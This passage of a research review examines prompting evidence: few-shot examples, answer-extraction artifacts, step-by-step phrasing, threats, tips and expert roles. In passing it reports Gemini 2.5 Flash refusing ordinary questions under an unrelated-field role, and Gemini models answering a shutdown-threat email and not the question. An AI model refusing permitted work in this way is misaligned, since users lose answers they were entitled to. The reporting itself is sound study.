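Pushkin and colleagues scored the same solutions in two ways, which makes the separation possible. They tested three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics. They averaged the results over ten runs, each using examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems.

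GSM8K's own solutions end with four hash signs and the final number. The first extraction method was a rule that searched the output for that pattern. The second was a further prompt asking the model to state its final answer as a single number. These are the percentages correct for each number of examples:

| Model and extraction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral, rule | – | 60.8 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
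| Mathstral, prompted | 83.8 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5, rule | – | 3.0 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 88.6 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1, rule | – | 10.6 | 51.6 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 67.3 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |

(The zero-shot outputs follow no fixed layout, so their scores belong with the prompted rows.)

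The prompted row shows that Qwen2.5 could do the arithmetic all along, so the rise in its rule-based score from 3.0% to 81.1% is not evidence that it learned arithmetic from the examples. With one example, the rule could find no answer in 96.5% of its outputs. The other fifteen examples mainly taught the model to write the hash signs.

Let $S_0$ be the zero-shot score, and let $S_{\text{rule}}$ and $S_{\text{prompted}}$ be the scores with examples under each extraction method. The apparent effect of the examples then splits into two parts:

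$$S_{\text{rule}}-S_0=(S_{\text{prompted}}-S_0)+(S_{\text{rule}}-S_{\text{prompted}})$$

The first bracket is the change in how many problems the model solves. The second is the loss from correct answers that the rule misses. With a single example, in percentage points:

| Model | Apparent effect | Change in problems solved | Loss in extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | −23.0 | −11.6 | −11.4 |
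| Qwen2.5 | −85.6 | −1.7 | −83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | −56.7 | +10.7 | −67.4 |

For Llama even the direction is wrong. The rule makes one example look disastrous, when in fact it helped the model solve more problems.

Pushkin and colleagues also tried telling the models which format to use, and this nearly closed the gap between the two extraction methods. But it lowered Qwen2.5's prompted score with one example from 86.9% to 83.4%, so following the format seems to have made that model less accurate. The other two models lost little or nothing.

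Answer extraction can also understate zero-shot accuracy. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, two widely available evaluation harnesses. For GSM8K, both take the last number in the output as the answer. But zero-shot prompts often tell the model to put its answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and the model may keep writing after the box. In the cookie problem, it might box the correct answer, 6, and then add that this is fair to all 16 people. The harness would read 16 and mark the answer wrong.

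With the original rule for extracting answers, eight examples beat no examples. When Cheng and colleagues changed the rule to read the number in the box, the zero-shot prompt beat every few-shot prompt in that comparison. They also blanked out parts of the examples while keeping the original rule. Scores fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx" and fell again when they also replaced the solutions, but the examples still helped as long as the closing phrase "So the answer is" remained. When they removed that phrase too, the score returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level, which indicates that most of the examples' benefit came from providing a layout the harness could read.

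An extraction rule favors prompts that produce the answer format its programmer expected. The two studies found errors in opposite directions on the same benchmark, so a published comparison of few-shot and zero-shot prompts means little unless it reports how the harness extracted the answers.

### What remains after fair scoring

Some of the harm from examples is real. Mathstral's best score with examples from the dataset was 74.2%, using eight examples and the format instruction. Given only the question, it scored 83.8%. Mistral's official few-shot score of 77.1%, which Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce, is also well below that.

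The effect on Qwen2.5 was much smaller. Pushkin and colleagues write that the model scored at most 83.4% with dataset examples, but their table lists 87.6% for four examples with prompted extraction, only a point below the zero-shot score. With 16 examples, the loss was about 4 points.

Llama gained 13 points from four examples. Without them, it often gave an answer first and justified it afterward, and the examples corrected this. Adding "Let's think step by step" with no examples also corrected it, and Llama then scored 81.4%, slightly more than with any number of dataset examples.

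Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples show a model how to reason, but they also push it toward someone else's style and layout and give it unrelated problems to take into account. Once a model reasons well unaided, the examples still have these drawbacks but provide little benefit.

To test the part about style, they had each model solve the 7,500 training problems itself, kept the solutions with correct answers and used those as examples. With eight examples, Mathstral now scored 83.3%, against 73.0% with the dataset's solutions. Nearly the whole loss had disappeared, which suggests that the trouble lay in how the examples were written and not in having examples at all. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because keeping only the problems a model gets right may also make the examples easier.)

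Even so, these examples rarely did much better than none. The best version used solutions that the models had written after the step-by-step sentence:

| Model | Zero-shot, step by step | With self-written examples, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 86.1 | 84.8–85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.9 | 91.1–91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 81.4 | 81.1–84.4 |

Only Llama's 84.4%, with 16 examples, is a gain of more than a point over the zero-shot prompt.

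Cheng and colleagues reached a similar result with a wider range of models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters or more. They added MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems from school competitions, and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, from random selection to methods that favor long solutions or varied problems. All their prompts, with or without examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning. With corrected extraction, the few-shot scores were mostly equal to or lower than the zero-shot scores. When they varied the number of examples, few-shot prompts beat zero-shot prompts by at most about 0.2 points, which is two or three problems on GSM8K.

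Examples did help some models solve more problems. LLaMA2-7B and the original Qwen-7B, both from 2023, improved significantly, as did the small LLaMA3.2-1B. But Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than the two 2023 models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that by the time of Qwen2.5, developers had trained their models on so much worked reasoning that a few more examples added little.

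Comparing a new prompting method only with the standard few-shot baseline can therefore make the method look helpful when it isn't. Suppose a new method raises Mathstral's score from the few-shot baseline of 74% to 82%. The model scores 83.8% when given only the question.

Neither study includes a reasoning model in the sense used here. Pushkin and colleagues call Mathstral "reasoning-specialized" because Mistral tuned it on mathematics, but it doesn't produce the long attempts that reinforcement learning encourages. The results show that examples had largely stopped helping good instruction-tuned models with school mathematics by 2024. Finding out whether examples harm reasoning models would require experiments on those models.

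### Do models ignore the examples?

Cheng and colleagues propose that strong models make little use of the examples in mathematics prompts. They replaced half of the examples' text with "XXX", replaced all of it, or shuffled the words. In most cases, Qwen2.5's accuracy hardly changed. The 72-billion-parameter version sometimes did slightly better with half the text replaced.

This resembles Min and colleagues' finding that random labels did little harm in classification, but here even the inputs could be nonsense. It also fits Cheng and colleagues' other evidence. If the prompt already includes instructions to reason and to box the answer, the examples add no information.

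They also found that Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads connected the answer only weakly to the examples in the prompt. This evidence is less persuasive, because the main illustration comes from one attention head on one test question, and a weak connection doesn't prove that the examples had no influence.

Other figures in the same paper suggest that the examples do have some effect. LLaMA3.1-8B scored almost the same on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but 183 problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It got 92 problems wrong only without examples, 91 wrong only with them, and another 91 wrong both ways. The software always picked the most probable next token, so chance in sampling can't explain the changes.

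It is too strong to say that the models ignored the content of the examples, because including it changed individual answers even though it didn't improve performance on average. Template changes also altered individual answers in Hua and colleagues' experiments.

### Reasoning models with similar solved problems

Perhaps the usual examples are too simple. GSM8K's solutions take a few lines, whereas a reasoning model may write several pages. Wang and colleagues therefore gave reasoning models better examples, using long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 from a collection of 114,000. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar solved problems.

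They tested three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Adding examples lowered every model's accuracy on both benchmarks, and more examples lowered it further. On AIME, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

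Style alone does not easily explain the losses of the R1-trained models, because they had learned from solutions just like the ones in the prompt. Mathstral, by contrast, lost almost nothing when the examples were in its own style. One difference is that Pushkin and colleagues chose problems at random, whereas Wang and colleagues chose close matches, which models are more likely to copy. The examples also differed in length. R1's solutions are long, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer inputs alone lowered reasoning performance. Testing random and closely matched examples of equal length on the same reasoning model would help distinguish these explanations.

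Wang and colleagues identify two ways the examples misled the models. The first is semantic misleading, where a model mistakes a similar-looking problem for the same one and copies steps from it. In their illustration, the example problem is to find two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question is about eight-digit multiples of 22 made from the same digits. The model reused the idea of two groups and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

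This is a strange choice of illustration, because the copied conclusion that the two sums must be equal is true. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the difference between the sums to be a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must be even too. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but any four of the digits add up to at least 10, so the difference must be 0. The model's mistake may instead have been copying the step without justifying it, or neglecting the requirement that the last digit be even.

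The second failure, strategy transfer failure, occurs when the example contains a useful method that the model doesn't use. In one case, the example's solution turns a rule about neighbors into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. The test question has a row of 16 chairs and requires that no occupied chair have occupied chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The model should have listed the forbidden triples in the same way. Instead, it simplified the rule to "no two are adjacent". With eight people, the correct rule allows 2,907 sets of chairs and the simplified one allows 9.

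These are individual cases, and they don't show how often each failure occurs. A further experiment gives some idea of where the harm enters. Let $x$ be the question, $D$ the examples, $z$ the model's reasoning and $y$ its final answer. Then

$$p(y,z\mid x,D)=p(z\mid x,D)\;p(y\mid x,z,D)$$

The examples can affect both the reasoning (the first factor) and how the model turns that reasoning into an answer (the second). Wang and colleagues let two models reason with an example in view, then removed $D$ from the second factor by deleting the example and having the models write the answer from the question and the reasoning alone. Accuracy improved but stayed below the zero-shot level, so some of the damage was already in the reasoning.

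### Turning examples into advice

In their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), the model first compares the example's question with the new one. It then reads the example's solution and notes which techniques should carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem using those notes, without seeing the example's solution. An extended version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests improvements to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best.

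All this takes extra computation, so a fair comparison has to give the zero-shot prompt extra computation too. Wang and colleagues did so by majority vote, where the model answers the question several times and the most common answer wins. They matched I2S with a vote of 3 and I2S+ with a vote of 32, going by the number of times the model processes the question. The scores are percentages correct:

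| Benchmark and model | Zero-shot | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
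| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

I2S beats the zero-shot prompt in every row, so examples don't have to hurt if the model uses them indirectly. Its lead over the vote of 3 is small, especially on GPQA. On AIME, the vote of 32, which needs no examples, beats I2S+ for all three models.

The I2S+ column also somewhat overstates how well the method works. Wang and colleagues separately list the scores after one, two and three rounds of refinement, and each I2S+ result is the best of the three. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME, the best score came after one round, and further rounds lowered it. Choosing the number of rounds by looking at the test results favors the method, as choosing the best of many prompts does.

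It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the examples. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on AIME when it only criticized and revised its own solution, compared with 54.0% with I2S. Running the I2S steps without any example would show how much the example contributes.

Wang and colleagues also tested I2S on two OpenAI models. It raised GPT-4.1's AIME score from 34% to 48%, but GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model and may have gained mostly from the extra steps. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA. Its AIME gain amounts to four more correct answers out of 150, over five runs of 30 problems.

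### When the output rules decide the result

Newer open models don't show such a uniform loss. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared prompts on seven models from Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 families. Two of their prompts both ended with "Let's think step by step", and only one contained examples, so comparing these two isolates the effect of the examples. The table gives the percentage correct without examples and then with them:

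| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.2 → 68.1 | 89.1 → 93.7 | 41.8 → 69.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 79.0 → 75.2 | 89.1 → 89.1 | 42.2 → 69.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5 → 71.0 | 76.9 → 72.7 | 51.0 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.6 → 80.7 | 39.5 → 48.7 | 12.2 → 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0 → 81.9 | 34.0 → 52.5 | 5.8 → 12.4 |

ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The first two columns use 238 questions each, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is about six questions. The larger differences include both gains and losses.

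The Qwen3 scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks are suspiciously low. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B scored 5.8%, while always choosing option A would score 23.8%. Lack of knowledge alone would not produce a score that low. The output rules are the likely cause. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt told the models to think step by step but also to return a single letter with no explanation, and the harness cut them off after 256 tokens. On GSM8K, the limits were four short steps and 512 tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning, which writes long reasoning regardless of instructions, gave no answer that the harness could extract on 96 to 98% of the GSM8K problems.

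Examples that show a bare letter or a short solution could help a model fit into those limits. A follow-up experiment supports this. Manik and Wang reran 500 ARC-Challenge questions on four of the models, this time allowing a few short steps of reasoning before a clearly marked answer. Average accuracy was:

| Output rule | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 57.9% | 63.8% |
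| Short reasoning, then letter | 89.3% | 82.3% |

Examples raised the score by 5.9 points under the first rule and lowered it by 7.0 under the second. Changing the rule affected the score far more than adding examples did. A test that restricts a reasoning model's output can therefore make examples look useful when they are mainly helping the model work within the restriction.

The quality of the examples may explain some of the losses. The GSM8K examples were one-step problems, such as adding 12 notebooks to 15. The first MATH example was "Compute 7 + 8", while the test questions came from the three easier levels of a competition benchmark. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's score on those questions fell from 64.3% to 57.1% with the examples. It might have copied their brevity, although Gemma-4-E4B improved slightly with the same ones. Better examples might have given a different result, so these figures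 are better evidence about one set of prompts than about few-shot prompting of Gemma 4.

### Classification still benefits

The clearest recent evidence in favor of examples comes from classification. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four examples on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and on Qwen3-8B. They tested both models with a direct question and with an instruction to think step by step. The five datasets cover news topics, types of question, the sentiment of film reviews, and irony and sarcasm in tweets. Again, the first figure in each cell is the percentage correct without examples and the second is with them:

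| Dataset | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 87.8 → 88.6 | 86.5 → 88.2 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 84.1 → 85.0 |
| TREC-QC (questions) | 93.0 → 93.6 | 92.6 → 93.6 | 80.2 → 77.2 | 78.9 → 87.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.5 → 96.0 | 95.2 → 96.2 | 92.1 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| SemEval-2018 (irony) | 85.4 → 86.7 | 85.5 → 89.0 | 49.1 → 61.7 | 66.5 → 78.2 |
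| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | 82.8 → 83.9 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 32.1 → 43.9 | 58.6 → 72.2 |

GPT-5.2 gained in all ten comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points. Some gains were tiny, such as the 0.6 points on TREC-QC, which is three questions out of 500. But if the examples made no difference, all five datasets would improve only about one time in 32, so the pattern is probably not luck.

The gains were largest for irony and sarcasm because these labels, unlike the answers to mathematics problems, depend partly on the judgment of the people who labeled the dataset. Examples can show how those people applied the labels. Without examples, Qwen3-8B's direct answers on iSarcasmEval were right only 32.1% of the time, although there are just two possible labels, which suggests that the model was using one label far too often. Four examples raised its accuracy, but not to 50%.

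The one loss in the table, Qwen3-8B's direct answers on TREC-QC, may have occurred because the dataset has six categories and four examples leave at least two of them without an illustration. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to predict the labels that appeared in its examples, and Qwen3-8B may have done the same. Qwen3-8B gained 8 points on TREC-QC when it reasoned first, and the reasoning may have made it less dependent on the examples' labels.

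These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues'. GPT-5.2 can reason at length, but Guo and colleagues don't state its reasoning effort, and they limited each ordinary answer to 512 tokens. It may have done little or no reasoning of the kind that examples disrupted in the AIME experiments. The tasks also differ. Sorting messages under a company's own rules is much like the sarcasm test, because the model can't know those rules until someone states or demonstrates them, whereas a hard mathematics problem has no such rules to convey.

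The results also don't show how examples affect models released after GPT-5.2. Examples already raised GPT-5.2's scores much less than Qwen3-8B's on most of the datasets, and a stronger model starting from a higher score would have less room to improve. But a model can't work out where a particular organization sets its boundaries from general ability alone, so some benefit could well persist.

### Base models and the length of examples

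The case for including examples is strongest for base models, because a prompt without them may not even make clear that an answer is expected. Developers still rely on few-shot prompts to test these models. Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, used five examples for most of its knowledge tests when comparing its new base model with several others.

The team found that the quality and length of the examples could substantially change scores on reasoning tests. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, examples with longer reasoning generally gave better results, although individual models responded differently. The team therefore chose examples that worked well for several models. This is the reverse of the problem with "Compute 7 + 8", because a base model seems to match the length of its reasoning to the length of the examples, and more reasoning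 usually helps.

On harder problems, the same tendency becomes a drawback because even a long example can limit the model to less reasoning than the problem needs. For competition mathematics and programming, the team gave no examples and let the models decide how much to write. Base models often make formatting errors without examples, so the team sampled many answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one was correct. On the 2026 AIME, its model solved 96.7% of the problems within 32 attempts. This result measures whether the model can solve the problems at all, and is weak evidence of how reliably it would do so in a single attempt.

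Whether a base model can work without examples depends on the model. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, appears in both parts of the evaluation. The scores below are for a single attempt:

| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1% | close to 0% |

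The two columns also differ in their sampling settings, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the example exactly, but a fall from 38.1% to almost nothing is hard to attribute to sampling. The first three models look equal with one example but are as much as 26 points apart with none.

Training probably accounts for some of this. The last stage of the Alice model's pretraining used 280 billion tokens and focused on reasoning and tool use. As a base model, it had not yet been trained to follow requests, but it had already seen a lot of worked reasoning and could start reasoning from the question alone. The old rule that base models need examples no longer holds on hard problems for models trained this way, and evaluators who follow it may underestimate them.

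## Tests of other common advice: step-by-step instructions, roles and incentives

Much prompting advice is about the wording of the request rather than the use of examples, such as asking the model to think step by step, saying "please", promising it money, or telling it that it is an expert. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested such advice in a series called the Prompting Science Reports. Most of it made little difference to average scores, although the wording could matter a lot on a single question.

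### "Let's think step by step"

Besides nearly quadrupling text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K, this phrase took the model from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic problems. It had a similar effect on Google's PaLM, which went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Added text | Correct on MultiArith |
|---|---|
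| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| None | 17.7% |

Phrases that encouraged reasoning helped, and irrelevant or misleading ones didn't. The benefit also depended on the task. The phrase raised the score by only about 3 points on one set of simpler arithmetic problems and lowered it by about 3 on another. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

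These results come from 2022, and later ones are less encouraging. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* reports new tests of the step-by-step phrase and several other zero-shot techniques on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The published benefits did not replicate well.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, the second Wharton report, tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt, which gives 4,950 answers per model and prompt. One prompt said "Think step by step", and another told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. A default prompt said neither. The table shows how much higher average accuracy was with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one, for the models whose figures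 the researchers' summary gives:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

(The summary gives these changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.)

The reasoning models took 20 to 80% longer with the step-by-step prompt, an extra 10 to 20 seconds per question, and gained about 3 points at best. The other models took 35 to 600% longer, but some of them gained much more.

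Even the larger gains probably overstate how much the phrase helps in ordinary use, because the direct prompt forbade the model to explain itself and few users do that. A 13.5-point gain over that prompt could mean that the phrase helps or that the ban hurts. The default prompt, which had no such ban, helps to separate the two. Many of the models reasoned under it without being told to, and asking those models for steps made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because the default prompt also left out an instruction about the format of the answer.

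### What counts as passing a question

Average accuracy went up for the non-reasoning models, but the share of questions answered correctly on every attempt fell for several of them. By that stricter measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points, GPT-4o didn't change significantly, and the others got worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling by 17.2 points.

Whether a model passes a question can depend on the standard used. The Wharton researchers use three: correct answers in a majority of trials (51%), in 90% and in 100%. With 25 trials, these require 13, 23 and 25 correct answers. A model that answers correctly in 15 of the 25 trials therefore passes by the majority standard and fails by the other two.

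In an invented example, a model answers five easy and five hard questions 25 times each. When asked directly, it gets each easy question right all 25 times and each hard one right 5 times. When asked to think step by step, it gets each easy question right 23 times and each hard one right 15 times.

| Measure | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 76% |
| Questions passed by majority | 50% | 100% |
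| Questions passed at 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Questions passed at 100% | 50% | 0% |

Reasoning helps on the hard questions but causes occasional errors on the easy ones. The step-by-step prompt is better for someone who asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, while the direct prompt is better when even one error on the easy questions is unacceptable.

The number of trials matters too. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each independent trial, its probability of getting at least $t$ of $n$ trials right is

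$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each trial ($p=0.6$), it gets a majority of 25 trials right about 85% of the time, but at least 90% of them right only about once in 2,300 attempts. At $p=0.99$, it gets all 25 trials right 78% of the time, but all of 100 trials only 37% of the time. A "100% correct" score is therefore easier to reach with 25 trials than with 100.

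*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first Wharton report, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times on each question. It reports that the models did no better than random guessing at the strictest standard, which requires a correct answer in all 100 trials. This comparison somewhat understates their performance. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, but a guesser would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row, so a model that meets this standard on a quarter of the questions is doing better than chance.

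### Politeness and formatting

The first report also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o did up to 60 percentage points better with the polite version on some questions and with the command on others, but the differences roughly canceled out over the whole benchmark.

A 60-point difference is hard to explain by luck. With 100 trials per prompt, random variation in the difference has a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so the wording did affect performance on those questions. But a user can't predict from these results which questions will go better with "please", so the effect has little practical use. Because the effect varies by question, trying a prompt on one favorite question and drawing a general conclusion can be misleading.

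Formatting had a more consistent effect. The standard prompt told the model to reply with "The correct answer is" and then the answer. When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, performance dropped, though part of the drop may come from how answers were extracted.

### Threats and tips

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models, using GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. They tried eight additions to the prompt, including offers of $1,000 and $1 trillion, and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy.

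On GPQA, five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold. The effects were small. For example, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that the question was very important to the user's career changed its accuracy by 4 points. On MMLU-Pro, ten of the 40 comparisons were significant, nine of them for the two Gemini models.

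Two additions had larger effects. One was a made-up email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed. This sharply lowered the Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The other was a made-up scenario that raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost 10 points, though none of the other four models showed a comparable gain. In this scenario, the model was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and good work would earn a billion dollars. The scenario combines a role, a threat, a reward and a hint to check the answer, so it's unclear from the experiment which part helped.

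Meincke and colleagues also report swings of up to 36 points on individual questions. These are less convincing than the 60-point swings from the first report. With 25 trials per prompt, the standard deviation of a difference can be as high as 14 points, so some gaps of 36 points could arise by chance among thousands of comparisons.

### Expert roles

The fourth report, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of giving six models a role, or persona, such as a world-class expert in physics. It used GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, again with 25 trials each. On GPQA, no expert role significantly improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles produced no significant gain for five of the six models. The exception was again Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 points as an engineering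 expert.

o4-mini was less accurate on GPQA when the researchers told it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a role from an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 11 of 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. But the same model scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA when given the role of a young child who sometimes mixes things up. With so many combinations of role and model, an isolated result like this could be due to chance.

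The baseline in this study already described each model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measures the effect of adding a specific expert role to that description. The effect might be slightly larger if the baseline had no such description.

In October 2026, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reported the opposite result. Their role prompts beat both the plain question and "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of the combinations of model and benchmark, with gains of up to 44 points. The studies differ in several ways:

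| | Basil and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, including 3 reasoning models | 20, none of them reasoning models |
| Questions | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro | Seven older benchmarks |
| Baseline | The same prompt without the role | Plain question; "Let's think step by step" |
| Role scores shown | Each role separately | Best role and position for each model and benchmark |
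| Significance tests | Yes | No |

Selecting the best role prompt affects the two-thirds figure most. For each open-weight model, Khan and colleagues tried two roles in three positions (before the question, after it, or split around it), reported the best of the six scores, and compared it with two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, one of the six role prompts would still score highest three-quarters of the time, so winning two-thirds of the time is no evidence that roles help.

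The 44-point gain from adding a role is too large to be luck, but answer extraction might explain it. The gain came from Gemma3-12b on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options. Without a role, the model scored 20.9% with the plain question and 23.2% with the step-by-step phrase, about what guessing would give. The same model solved over 85% of GSM8K problems without a role, and roles added only a point or two there. GSM8K problems have numeric answers, whereas AQuA-RAT answers are letters. The harness looked for the first text in the output that fit the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E, so an output that discussed option A before choosing D could be marked wrong. The role prompt may just have led Gemma to state its choice in a form the harness could read.

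Another experiment in the paper provides similar evidence. Gemma2-9b scored 3.9% on AQuA-RAT when told to be a poet. Random guessing would score about 20%, so a loss of mathematical ability probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

The role prompts also changed the reasoning instruction, from "Let's think step by step" to the clearer "to think step-by-step before answering". When Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur", scores fell, but usually by only a few points. They ran this test on four models that had gained from a role on AQuA-RAT, and three would still have beaten both baselines with the "amateur" prompt. Much of the advantage evidently didn't depend on claiming expertise.

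Both studies tested GPT-4o, and their results for it agree more closely than their overall findings do. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a role raised its AQuA-RAT score by 8 points. On the other six benchmarks, its best score with a predefined role ranged from 3 points below the stronger baseline to 1.4 points above it. Together, the studies give little reason to expect an expert role to make a capable model more accurate. Some of the gains Khan and colleagues found for small models may be real, but identifying them would require a better rule for extracting answers and new questions for testing the chosen role.

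Roles may be more useful where style matters. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that a short expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. On MT-Bench, where another language model rates open-ended answers out of ten, long roles raised scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information from a text, but lowered them for coding, mathematics and the humanities. One model's draft of an email to a supervisor went from 7 to 9 when the role led it to add a subject line and ask for specific feedback. No category gained more than 0.65 points, and each has only ten questions, so the division between categories is tentative.

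Hu and colleagues also found that a "safety monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate for requests designed to get around its safeguards from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. A role can change how a model behaves without improving what it knows. This would explain why assigning a role seems to help people who use models to write, while Basil and colleagues found almost no effect on multiple-choice science questions.

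### Reasoning effort

The Wharton reports cover models from 2024 and 2025. GPQA Diamond could no longer show much difference between prompts on the best current models. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks, has stopped using it for new models because the top scores are around 95%. On reasoning models, a setting now does much of what the instruction "think step by step" used to do.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured the effect of this setting on eight models while keeping the prompts fixed. These are the average percentages correct on GPQA Diamond for four of them, with four attempts per question:

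| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
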